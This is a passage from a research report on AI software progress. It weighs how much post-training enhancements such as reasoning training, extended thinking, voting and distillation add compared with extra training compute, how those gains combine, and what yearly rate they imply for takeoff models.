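The last three systems would score about the same on the benchmarks. A takeoff model that counted only the tenfold gain would treat them as equivalent, even though the larger model gives the company 6 to 19 times as many researchers.

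The company could buy more chips, but this takes time. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the extra inference compute would use up 1.5 to 2.5 years of growth (this report's arithmetic). Chips are also in short supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

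The example probably overstates the compute needed, because it assumes every question needs the full amount of thinking. If one question in ten needed 40 times the tokens and the rest needed the same number as before, the average answer would use 4.9 times as many tokens, and the chips could run about 12,000 researchers.

Most of the extra inference compute also comes from extended thinking rather than from reasoning training itself. Under the previous section's even split, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had a gain of about 3.2, and it generated 2 to 3 times as many tokens. By the same formula, it used only 1.1 to 1.7 times as much inference compute as the matching larger model.

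### Ord's case that most of the gain is inference

Epoch AI's even split attributes some of the benefit of longer outputs to training. Ord corrects for this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and concludes that most of the gain came from longer outputs.

He took Epoch AI's data and plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it generated. The points lay close to a straight line. He then extended the line back to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used and measured how far below the line the older model scored. That gap is the gain from training when both models use the same number of tokens. He attributed the rest of the improvement to generating more tokens, up to 30 times as many on MATH Level 5.

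| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, and this affects the Mock AIME figure most. Ord reports that even with an S-shaped curve, the gain from training is still much the smaller part.

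Ord's percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's split, which uses multiples of training compute instead of points. We also can't infer from them what would have happened without the reasoning training. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 30 times as much on MATH Level 5. If its score hadn't improved, all 34 points would have depended on the training, but if it had gained 28 points, only 6 would have. Ord's chart has a single data point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

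Ord's main concern, though, is how much compute the gains require. He estimates that reasoning training added something like 1% to the total training compute of the first reasoning models, but that getting most of the benefit took about 30 times as much compute per answer. Developers train the model once, but the extra inference compute is needed every time someone uses it.

He also argues that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer outputs. On AIME, 100 times as much inference raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown in OpenAI's training chart, the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

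Ord checked his rule that ten times the reinforcement learning is worth three times the inference by comparing later models. OpenAI's o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. These results fit the rule, although OpenAI may have made other improvements between releases.

The same comparison shows that each OpenAI release needed about a third as many tokens as the one before to reach a given score. By Ord's illustrative figures, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning for o3 would have raised total training compute by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. That increase was well worth making for a widely used model, but only because reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total.

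### Two replies to Ord

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but doubts that the extra cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that, in general, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

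It also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning too limited to support the figure of 10,000. Ord partly answers the objection that the chart's compute axis is unlabelled. A later version includes relative numbers, which confirm that both axes cover about a hundredfold range. But the slopes still come from a few data points for one company's models, and better training methods could make them steeper.

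Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines what it costs to have AI agents do the increasingly long tasks that METR measures. Another reply, from Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, is that rising costs for such tasks may be no cause for concern, because people also cost more when they work for longer.

Suppose an AI system does a one-hour task for $10 when a person would charge $100. A year later, a new system does a four-hour task for $40 when a person would charge $400. The cost per task has risen fourfold, but AI still costs a tenth as much as a person. If the new system instead cost $40 to do the original one-hour task more reliably, AI would now cost 40% as much as a person. Redwood Research would call only this second case inference scaling.

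According to the post, most progress in 2025 was probably of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is plausible, but the post's graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they can't confirm it. Even with this distinction, the extra cost in the Claude comparison remains, because both models answered the same questions.

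### Where more thinking stops helping

Recent measurements suggest that longer outputs improve results only up to a point, which limits how far a developer can use them to make up for a shortage of training. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks and estimated the inference compute behind each answer. Accuracy at first rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, then levelled off at a point that depended on the task. On the easier benchmarks, it levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question.

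Their results for gpt-oss-20b, which has three levels of reasoning effort, show this within a single model.

| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |

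Only AIME still showed a large improvement from medium to high effort, and that test has just 30 questions.

Nearly all the models also used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. Prucs and colleagues think the models keep reasoning, often repetitively, on problems beyond their ability. Harder problems would also need more compute even if the models used it efficiently, so not all of the extra compute is wasted.

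Compute also grows faster than the number of tokens in long reasoning, because the model has to refer back to everything it has written for each new token. Prucs and colleagues calculate that referring back takes about 12% of the compute at 4,000 tokens and over half at 32,000. The compute figure for extended thinking in the earlier example is therefore probably too low for very long answers.

They also report that efficiency improved between 2023 and 2025, but their measure is hard to interpret. It divides accuracy by the logarithm of compute, so using ten times as much compute (10¹⁶ instead of 10¹⁵ FLOP) lowers a model's efficiency by only about 6%. A model can therefore look more efficient mainly because it is more accurate.

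A newer analysis, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), found that returns still diminished in every release period. Models with more training compute also did better at any given number of tokens. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, while those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million.

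Ruiloba Portilla puts this difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, and calls it consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. If the models with less training were also 3.2 times smaller, inference compute would differ by a factor of about 4.5 (this report's arithmetic). Even the corrected figure is rough, because the comparison mixes models from different developers and dates.

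The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

### Gains that lower the running cost

Some software improvements make a model more efficient to run without making it more capable. Caching stores the results of earlier computation so the model doesn't have to repeat it. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Both leave benchmark scores essentially unchanged, so their compute-equivalent gain is 1. But if such improvements made a model ten times as efficient to run, the same chips could run ten times as many AI researchers.

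Distilling a large model into a small one can also greatly reduce inference compute. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark results may overstate the reduction.

Developers can also use more compute in training to make a model that needs less compute to run. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law that training a smaller model on more text can cut inference compute about fivefold with no loss in performance, but takes about 16 times as much training compute. This would seem like a large step backwards if we looked only at training compute.

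Estimates of how fast running costs are falling vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, fell by a median of 73-fold a year. Weighting the more precise estimates more heavily gave 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without the group that contained the very expensive o1.

These are falls in cost, so they include cheaper hardware and may include price cuts, neither of which helps a company get more work from the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has a more relevant comparison, in which capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work (this report's arithmetic), though better chip designs may explain some of the gain.

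Falling costs don't necessarily make extended thinking a better choice than a larger model. Faster serving makes both cheaper, so the 6- to 19-fold difference in the earlier example could remain. The difference shrinks only if developers find ways to cut the cost of long reasoning more, such as training a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

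### Three ways of accounting

If we measure only training compute, every method that raises the score counts as software progress, however much inference compute it uses. This is the usual compute-equivalent gain. It ignores caching, and it suits someone who wants to know what a developer could achieve with a limited amount of training.

Another approach is to give the plain and enhanced models the same inference budget per question. The plain model might use it for a longer answer or a majority vote. This comparison is closest to the input a takeoff model requires, because it measures how much the work done by a fixed stock of chips has improved. Fine-tuning on better data clearly counts as software progress by this standard, and so does the context management that improved GPT-6 Astra's score while lowering its cost. A verifier that chooses among 100 answers counts only if it beats other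 uses of the same compute.

The gain from reasoning training depends on the token budget. Ord estimates a gain of 4 to 9 points when answers are as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With 30 times as many tokens, the gain could be much larger, because a model without reasoning training might not be able to use the extra tokens. Researchers should therefore compare models with and without reasoning training at several budgets.

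The third approach adds up all the compute for training and use. The next table, calculated for this report, compares extended thinking with the matching larger model from the earlier example. It assumes that reasoning training adds 20% to training compute, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate. All figures are multiples of the plain model's training compute.

| Inference the plain model would have used for the same work | Total with the larger model | Total with extended thinking |
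|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 to 7.2 |
| 1 | 13 | 21 to 61 |
| 10 | 42 | 201 to 601 |

Extended thinking takes much less total compute than a plain model for a few difficult problems, but much more for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The two totals are equal when the plain model's inference would have used between about 15% and 50% as much compute as its training.

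This table shows which improvements count under each approach.

| Improvement | Training compute only | Fixed inference budget | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on better data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extended thinking | Yes | Depends on the budget | Only with light use |
| Many answers and a verifier | Yes | Only if it beats other uses of the budget | Only with light use |
| Distillation | Yes, if we ignore the teacher's training | Yes | With heavy use, or if the teacher already exists |
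| Caching and faster serving | No | Yes | Yes |

An improvement can also move from one row to another. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between extra inference for a company's users and extra inference inside its training program. In the second case, the company could have a model reason at length about many problems, then train a new model to reach the same answers with less reasoning. The company would pay for most of the long reasoning once, and users would get the improvement at a lower running cost. Ruiloba Portilla finds that smaller models and falling costs have made this kind of loop more practical, but public data can't show whether companies are repeating it to build ever better models.

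## Do the gains multiply with each other and with pretraining improvements?

If a better prompt helps as much as five times the training compute and a verifier helps as much as ten times, using both is equivalent to fifty times the compute only if neither changes how much the other helps. Researchers have rarely tested whether this condition holds, and the limited evidence suggests that some gains overlap while others reinforce each other.

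### The interaction ratio

Let a be the compute-equivalent gain from adding enhancement A alone to a plain model, b the gain from adding B alone, and c the gain from adding both. Then:

Interaction ratio = c/(a × b)

The ratio is 1 if the gains multiply, below 1 if they overlap and above 1 if they reinforce each other. If the prompt and the verifier were worth 20 together, the ratio would be 20/50, or 0.4. The verifier would still be useful, but it would multiply the total by 4, from 5 to 20, instead of by 10.

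When the plain model's scores rise linearly with log compute, compute-equivalent gains multiply if and only if the score improvements add. If the combined improvement is smaller than the sum of the separate ones, the ratio of the combined gain to the product of the separate gains is 10^(−shortfall/slope). With a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a shortfall of 5 points gives a ratio of about 0.3 (this report's arithmetic). Near the top of a benchmark, points can't keep adding up, so the comparison should use log-odds.

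Two enhancements are likely to overlap when they correct the same mistakes, but they can also reinforce each other. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 20% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%. A majority vote will usually pick the wrong answer. If fine-tuning raises the right answer to 35% and lowers the wrong one to 25%, a vote over many attempts will nearly always pick the right answer.

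The same test works for an enhancement paired with a pretraining improvement. If the pretraining improvement gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale, the ratio is the enhancement's gain on the new base model divided by its gain on the old one.

### Combinations in AlphaCode and Minerva

AlphaCode, the programming-contest system, is one of the few cases with results for each added technique. Its developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a model with about a billion parameters. The model wrote 1,000 candidate programs per problem and submitted ten. Davidson and colleagues compiled the scores.

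| Technique added | What it does | Solve rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7% | |
| Masked language modelling | Adds practice at filling in hidden words | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering | Changes how sharp the model's predictions are in training | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings | Adds the problem's type and difficulty to the prompt | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Value conditioning | Labels example solutions as right or wrong, so wrong ones are useful too | 10.6% | +3.8 |
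| GOLD | Concentrates training on solutions the model already finds likely | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering | Groups programs that behave alike and submits one from each large group | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Value conditioning and GOLD added 5.6 points between them, slightly more than the total improvement of 5.5. With all six techniques, a 300-million-parameter model scored 7.5%, beating the plain billion-parameter model, which took about six times as much compute to train. The combined compute-equivalent gain is therefore above 6.

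This is a lower bound on c, and the table has no a or b for most of the techniques, because each one was added on top of the previous ones. Clustering might have helped if it had been added first, or it might need more than 1,000 candidates to be useful. Small changes such as the 0.1-point drop could easily be chance.

Minerva combined fine-tuning on scientific text with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains by fitting a straight line to the plain models' scores. The figures in the last column were calculated for this report.

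| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Extra factor from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

The extra factor is the value of voting in a model that already had the fine-tuning. To calculate the interaction ratio, we'd also need the value of voting in plain PaLM, which the estimates don't include. On OCWCourses, the ratio would be 3.6 if voting alone were worth 10, and 0.36 if it were worth 100.

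The contrast between OCWCourses and GSM8K doesn't settle the question either, because plain PaLM improves much faster with scale on some benchmarks than on others. The fit is also too rough to distinguish 5 from 6. The simpler calculation earlier in this report put the fine-tuning gain on GSM8K at 2.6. Another passage in the survey gives a combined gain of 30 on the science benchmarks, which doesn't match the table.

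Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as developers add enhancements for the same task, mostly because they find it hard to believe that the gains multiply in full. If the gains did, five enhancements that were each equivalent to 10 times the training compute would together be equivalent to 100,000 times (this report's arithmetic). Davidson and colleagues had too little data to test their suspicion, because few studies report results for enhancements both separately and together.

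The largest gains in their survey came from combinations of enhancements, including those in WebGPT and InstructGPT. But a combination can have a larger gain than any one of its parts even when the parts' effects overlap, so this doesn't show that the gains multiply. They also doubted each of the estimates for these combinations.

### A test on pretraining methods

The most direct test of whether gains multiply comes from pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* replaced the components of a small modern Transformer one at a time with older or alternative versions and estimated how much each change reduced efficiency. It then compared the product of these estimates with the measured effect of making all the changes together.

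| Comparison | Product of separate estimates | Measured together | Measured/product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer and early Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| Modern Transformer and LSTM | 21.7 | 7.9 | 0.36 |

The paper calls these gains sub-multiplicative, meaning that the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Here, that indicates that the components reinforce each other rather than overlap, because the paper measured most of the separate gains by removing components from a finished system, while the interaction ratio starts from a plain one.

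Suppose A and B each give a gain of 2 alone and 8 together, so they reinforce each other and the ratio is 2. Removing A from the complete system cuts the gain from 8 to 2, which makes A's gain look like 4. B's gain also looks like 4, and the product is 16, twice the true total. Now suppose they overlap, with gains of 4 each alone and 8 together. Removing either one cuts the gain from 8 to 4, which makes its gain look like only 2, and the product is 4, half the true total.

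A product of removal estimates that is too high therefore suggests that the components reinforce each other, at least if the interactions are mainly between pairs of components (this report's algebra). This fits the paper's own explanation, which compares the experiment to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine may perform far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

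The size of the effect is uncertain. With individual training curves instead of fitted scaling curves, the measured gains were 2.7 and 5.9, which changes the ratios in the last column to about 0.76 and 0.27. The models were also very small, and the experiments covered only pretraining. But the experiments show that multiplying published gains can overestimate or underestimate the combined gain, depending on whether the researchers added a technique to a plain system or removed it from a complete one.

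### What happens when the base model improves

Several enhancements help larger models more than smaller ones. Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought prompting did little for the smallest models in the original experiments, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, the smallest student gained least from reasoning distillation on open-ended mathematics. If better pretraining has the same effect as a larger model, the interaction ratio between these enhancements and better pretraining is above 1.

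Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives a reason to expect this more generally. In its account, post-training mostly draws out and strengthens useful behaviour that a model learned in pretraining, so a stronger base model has more to draw out. Its example is OLMoE, an open model whose developers raised its average score from 35 to 48 with a new round of post-training and almost no change to pretraining. That shows how much post-training can improve one base model, but to measure the interaction we'd need to apply the same post-training to a weaker and a stronger base.

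Other enhancements lose their value because the next model has already absorbed the behaviour in training, as Mathstral had with chain-of-thought prompting.

When a new model absorbs an enhancement, it is easy to count the enhancement's gain twice. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an old model with a chain-of-thought prompt performs like a plain model with 9 times the compute. Its successor reaches a gain of 18 without the prompt, and the prompt adds nothing. The best available system has improved twofold, from 9 to 18. Multiplying the new model's 18 by the old prompt's 9 would give 162, but the actual combined gain is 18, so the interaction ratio is 1/9. The base model's apparent improvement of 18 also includes most of the prompt's old gain.

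Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gain from older enhancements has carried over to newer models. The effects of reasoning training can also carry over to a supposedly plain model, as they did with DeepSeek-V3.

The gain from training on a teacher model's data can't multiply with pretraining progress at the frontier, because the best model has no better model to learn from. Such data mostly helps smaller models catch up.

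The benefit of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the training that came before it. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage on higher-quality or more specialized data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks, with the same total compute.

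Later training could also erase the benefit of better pretraining. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) points out that one earlier study found an advantage from adding instructions to pretraining data, but didn't check whether the advantage survived heavy fine-tuning on reasoning and reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reasoning training is probably the largest single enhancement, so it matters whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to give answers it could already find. In the second case, its gains should overlap heavily with those from methods that generate many answers and pick the best.

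*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 better indicates which problems it can solve at all.

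Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger teacher model's reasoning improved the results at every number of attempts.

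A made-up example shows how this pattern would affect the interaction ratio. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a score from 30% to 50%. Using a perfect checker to pick the best of 256 answers raises the original model's score to 80%, but doing both gives only 75%. With a slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the separate gains are 10x and about 320x, and the combined gain is about 180x, so the ratio is about 0.06. The overlap would be smaller without a good checker, because a right answer among the 256 is of little use if nobody can identify it.

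One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

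Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, it had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and on AIME, on five of six. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though they checked few problems by hand. The code benchmarks, where it is very hard to pass every test by guessing, showed the same pattern.

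A newer study supports much of their conclusion for models that had already learned to reason. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models from which their developers had started reinforcement learning. Yang split each change in score into three parts:

- Finishing is answering before the token budget runs out.
- Reliability is being right more often once the model has finished.
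- Reach is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the combined change from finishing and reliability. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, the gain came mostly from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

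The finishing result also suggests that the gains from training overlap with those from inference compute. On problems Yang selected because the trained model did better with 4,000 tokens, it scored 68% and the starting model scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting model scored 80%. On the problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the starting model rose from 38% to 59%, still below the trained model's 65%. Part of the trained model's advantage at small token budgets therefore comes from using fewer tokens to reach answers the starting model could already reach.

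There are some exceptions. Yang cites work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but its method used a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the base model's limit. The new ability may have come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation.

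Tasks with tools may also be different. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search a small collection of paragraphs. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table shows how many of 100 problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

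| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Reinforcement learning made five problems on the last task solvable and one unsolvable. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (this report's arithmetic), so the result is weak evidence of new ability. The evidence that reinforcement learning outperforms fine-tuning on the same 200 problems is more convincing, since nine problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning.

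*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved and suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on tasks where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though most experiments used fairly small open models and much less training than the leading companies now use. Yue and colleagues left open whether far more reinforcement learning, or training on long interactions with an environment, would change their result.

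If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable, it overlaps with repeated sampling but depends on pretraining to supply those abilities. Its interaction ratio could then be below 1 with answer selection and above 1 with better pretraining.

### Gains that grow with compute

Effective compute treats training compute and software efficiency as independent, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that historically they were not. Of its estimated 3,360-fold total gain at 2023 compute levels, a factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, and another factor of 3.7 came from a better balance between model size and data. Together, these two scale-dependent gains made up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

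Most later changes to the Transformer helped by about the same factor at every scale the researchers tested, but those factors were small. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

Algorithms can therefore appear to keep improving when ever larger Transformers are compared with LSTMs, even if nobody has discovered anything new. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, argues that this effect explains most of the yearly rate of progress that Ho and colleagues found.

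*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show why this matters. In the standard model, capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A again to 20 does nothing until the developer has more compute (this report's example). The formula is deliberately extreme, but it shows how a gain measured while compute was growing might not continue once compute stopped.

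The paper also offers a less pessimistic explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scales because they were planning to train at those scales. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for different improvements.

These results don't cover reasoning training or scaffolds. Chain-of-thought prompting could produce the same illusion, though, because the same prompt gives a larger gain on a larger model. The gain would then rise because compute grew rather than because prompts improved.

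### One-time and repeatable gains

Davidson and colleagues distinguish techniques that may give only a one-time gain from those that researchers can keep improving. Majority voting is simple, and without additional information there may not be a much better way to combine a set of answers. It raises performance when developers adopt it, but once they all use it, it adds nothing to later growth. Tools, fine-tuning data, prompts and scaffolds have more room to improve. For example, self-ask prompting, in which the model generates follow-up questions for itself, outperformed the original chain-of-thought prompts on some tasks.

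Even a repeatable technique can reach a limit, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out about engineering improvements for a particular chip and training setup. Developers may find a threefold speed-up after months of earlier work, but they can't use more than 100% of the chip's capacity.

Gains from successive versions of a technique can also overlap. Process supervision had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 over outcome supervision, so this gain comes on top of the earlier verifier's. If researchers had measured it against a model without any verifier, it would already have included the earlier verifier's gain, and multiplying the two would count that gain twice. Even the gain of 8 doesn't combine neatly with the earlier verifier's gain of at least 26, because the experiments used different models and different mathematics problems.

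### The experiment that would settle it

Eli and Joel, who extended the 2023 survey for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, concluded that existing data was insufficient and that experiments on how well enhancements combine should be a high priority. Davidson and colleagues also called for controlled tests of different combinations, partly to see whether the total gain has a ceiling.

A suitable design would train models of five sizes with each of two pretraining methods, one older and one newer. Researchers would then test every combination of, say, four enhancements: fine-tuning data, reasoning training, a tool and answer selection. There are 16 combinations, including the one with no enhancements, so there would be 160 systems to test but only ten pretraining runs. All the systems should have the same choice of inference budgets, since reasoning training and answer selection both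 benefit from more tokens.

The researchers would add each enhancement to the plain model and also remove it from the full system, because the two methods can give opposite impressions. To measure absorption, they could train another model on the enhanced models' outputs and see which enhancements still helped it.

The tests would need many questions. An interaction ratio depends on the scores of the plain model, the model with enhancement A, the model with enhancement B, and the model with both. With 1,000 questions and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent and scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, one standard error in the ratio is a factor of about 2 (this report's arithmetic). Two enhancements whose gains multiply exactly could easily appear to have a ratio of 0.5 or 2 instead of 1. Using the same questions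 for every system would reduce the error, as would choosing benchmarks on which plain models improve steeply with compute.

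## What yearly rate do the enhancements add, and which estimates already include them?

Nobody has reliably measured how much post-training enhancements add to software progress each year. The one detailed estimate is about tenfold a year, but it came with the caveat that the data were insufficient. Most of the recent estimates of software progress use the benchmark scores of finished models, so they already include some of the gains from enhancements. Adding a separate rate for enhancements would count those gains twice.

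### From a gain to a yearly rate

A compute-equivalent gain is a level. It tells us how much a technique improves a model, but not how long such an improvement took to arrive. A takeoff model projects software into the future, so it needs a rate, the factor by which software improves each year. If a gain of G accumulates over T years, then:

Yearly factor = G^(1/T)

The table, calculated for this report, applies this to a gain of 10 and to both ends of the typical range in the 2023 survey.

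| Gain | Over one year | Over two years | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The choice of period can affect the yearly rate more than the size of the gain does. A gain of 30 over four years gives almost the same rate as a gain of 5 over two. The differences between rates also grow when a forecaster extends them into the future. For a gain of 10, three more years at the same pace would multiply software efficiency by 1,000, 32 or 6, depending on whether the original gain took one, two or four years.

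The yearly rate implied by the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training depends on the period chosen. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, eight months after the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four months after the second. A tenfold gain is 32-fold a year if it took eight months and 1,000-fold a year if it took four. If we instead treat reasoning training as the next big step after chain-of-thought prompting, which dates from January 2022, the period is nearly three years and the rate is about 2.2-fold a year (this report's arithmetic).

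The shortest periods give absurdly high rates because they start just before a breakthrough and end just after it. It would be better to choose the dates first and then count every enhancement that appeared between them, even if some years had few or none. Even then, the rate will continue only if developers keep finding enhancements of similar value.

Reasoning training may have raised both the level of AI capabilities and their rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several possible trends on three measures of capability and found that the best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. A fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The faster trend isn't all software progress, because developers were increasing inference compute and reinforcement learning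 over the same months.

### The attempt to measure a trend

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), which Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote for SaferAI, is the most direct attempt to estimate a rate. They wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model could become as people kept improving it, so they imagined a fixed base model and estimated the total gain from all the enhancements available at each date.

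They started from the 2023 survey, added some techniques and adjusted the gains twice. They first adjusted the gains to reflect an "average task", since researchers tend to publish results on tasks that suit their technique. They divided the important tasks into five groups, and if a technique helped with only two of them, they counted about two fifths of its measured gain. For example, WebGPT's browser had a gain of about 20 on question answering, which they reduced to 8.

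The second adjustment was for overlap. When they combined two techniques of the same type, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1, called its composability. They estimated retrieval's gain at 2 but thought it did much the same job as a browser, so they gave it a power of 0.2. This raised the total for tools from 8 to 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Adding Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and a power of 0.3, brought the total to 16.

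By October 2023, the totals were 169 for data, 161 for answer selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. They put these in order from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and combined them with this formula:

Total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With M set to 0.6, the largest total counts in full and the others count for progressively less. A line fitted to the results rose by a factor of 10 a year.

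The yearly rate depends heavily on M, which they call arbitrary. The next table, calculated for this report, applies their formula to the same five totals with three values of M. The yearly factor is measured from May 2020, when few-shot prompting gave the first gain in their data, which was 26.

| M | Total gain by October 2023 | Yearly factor since May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3,200 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 9 |
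| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 29 |

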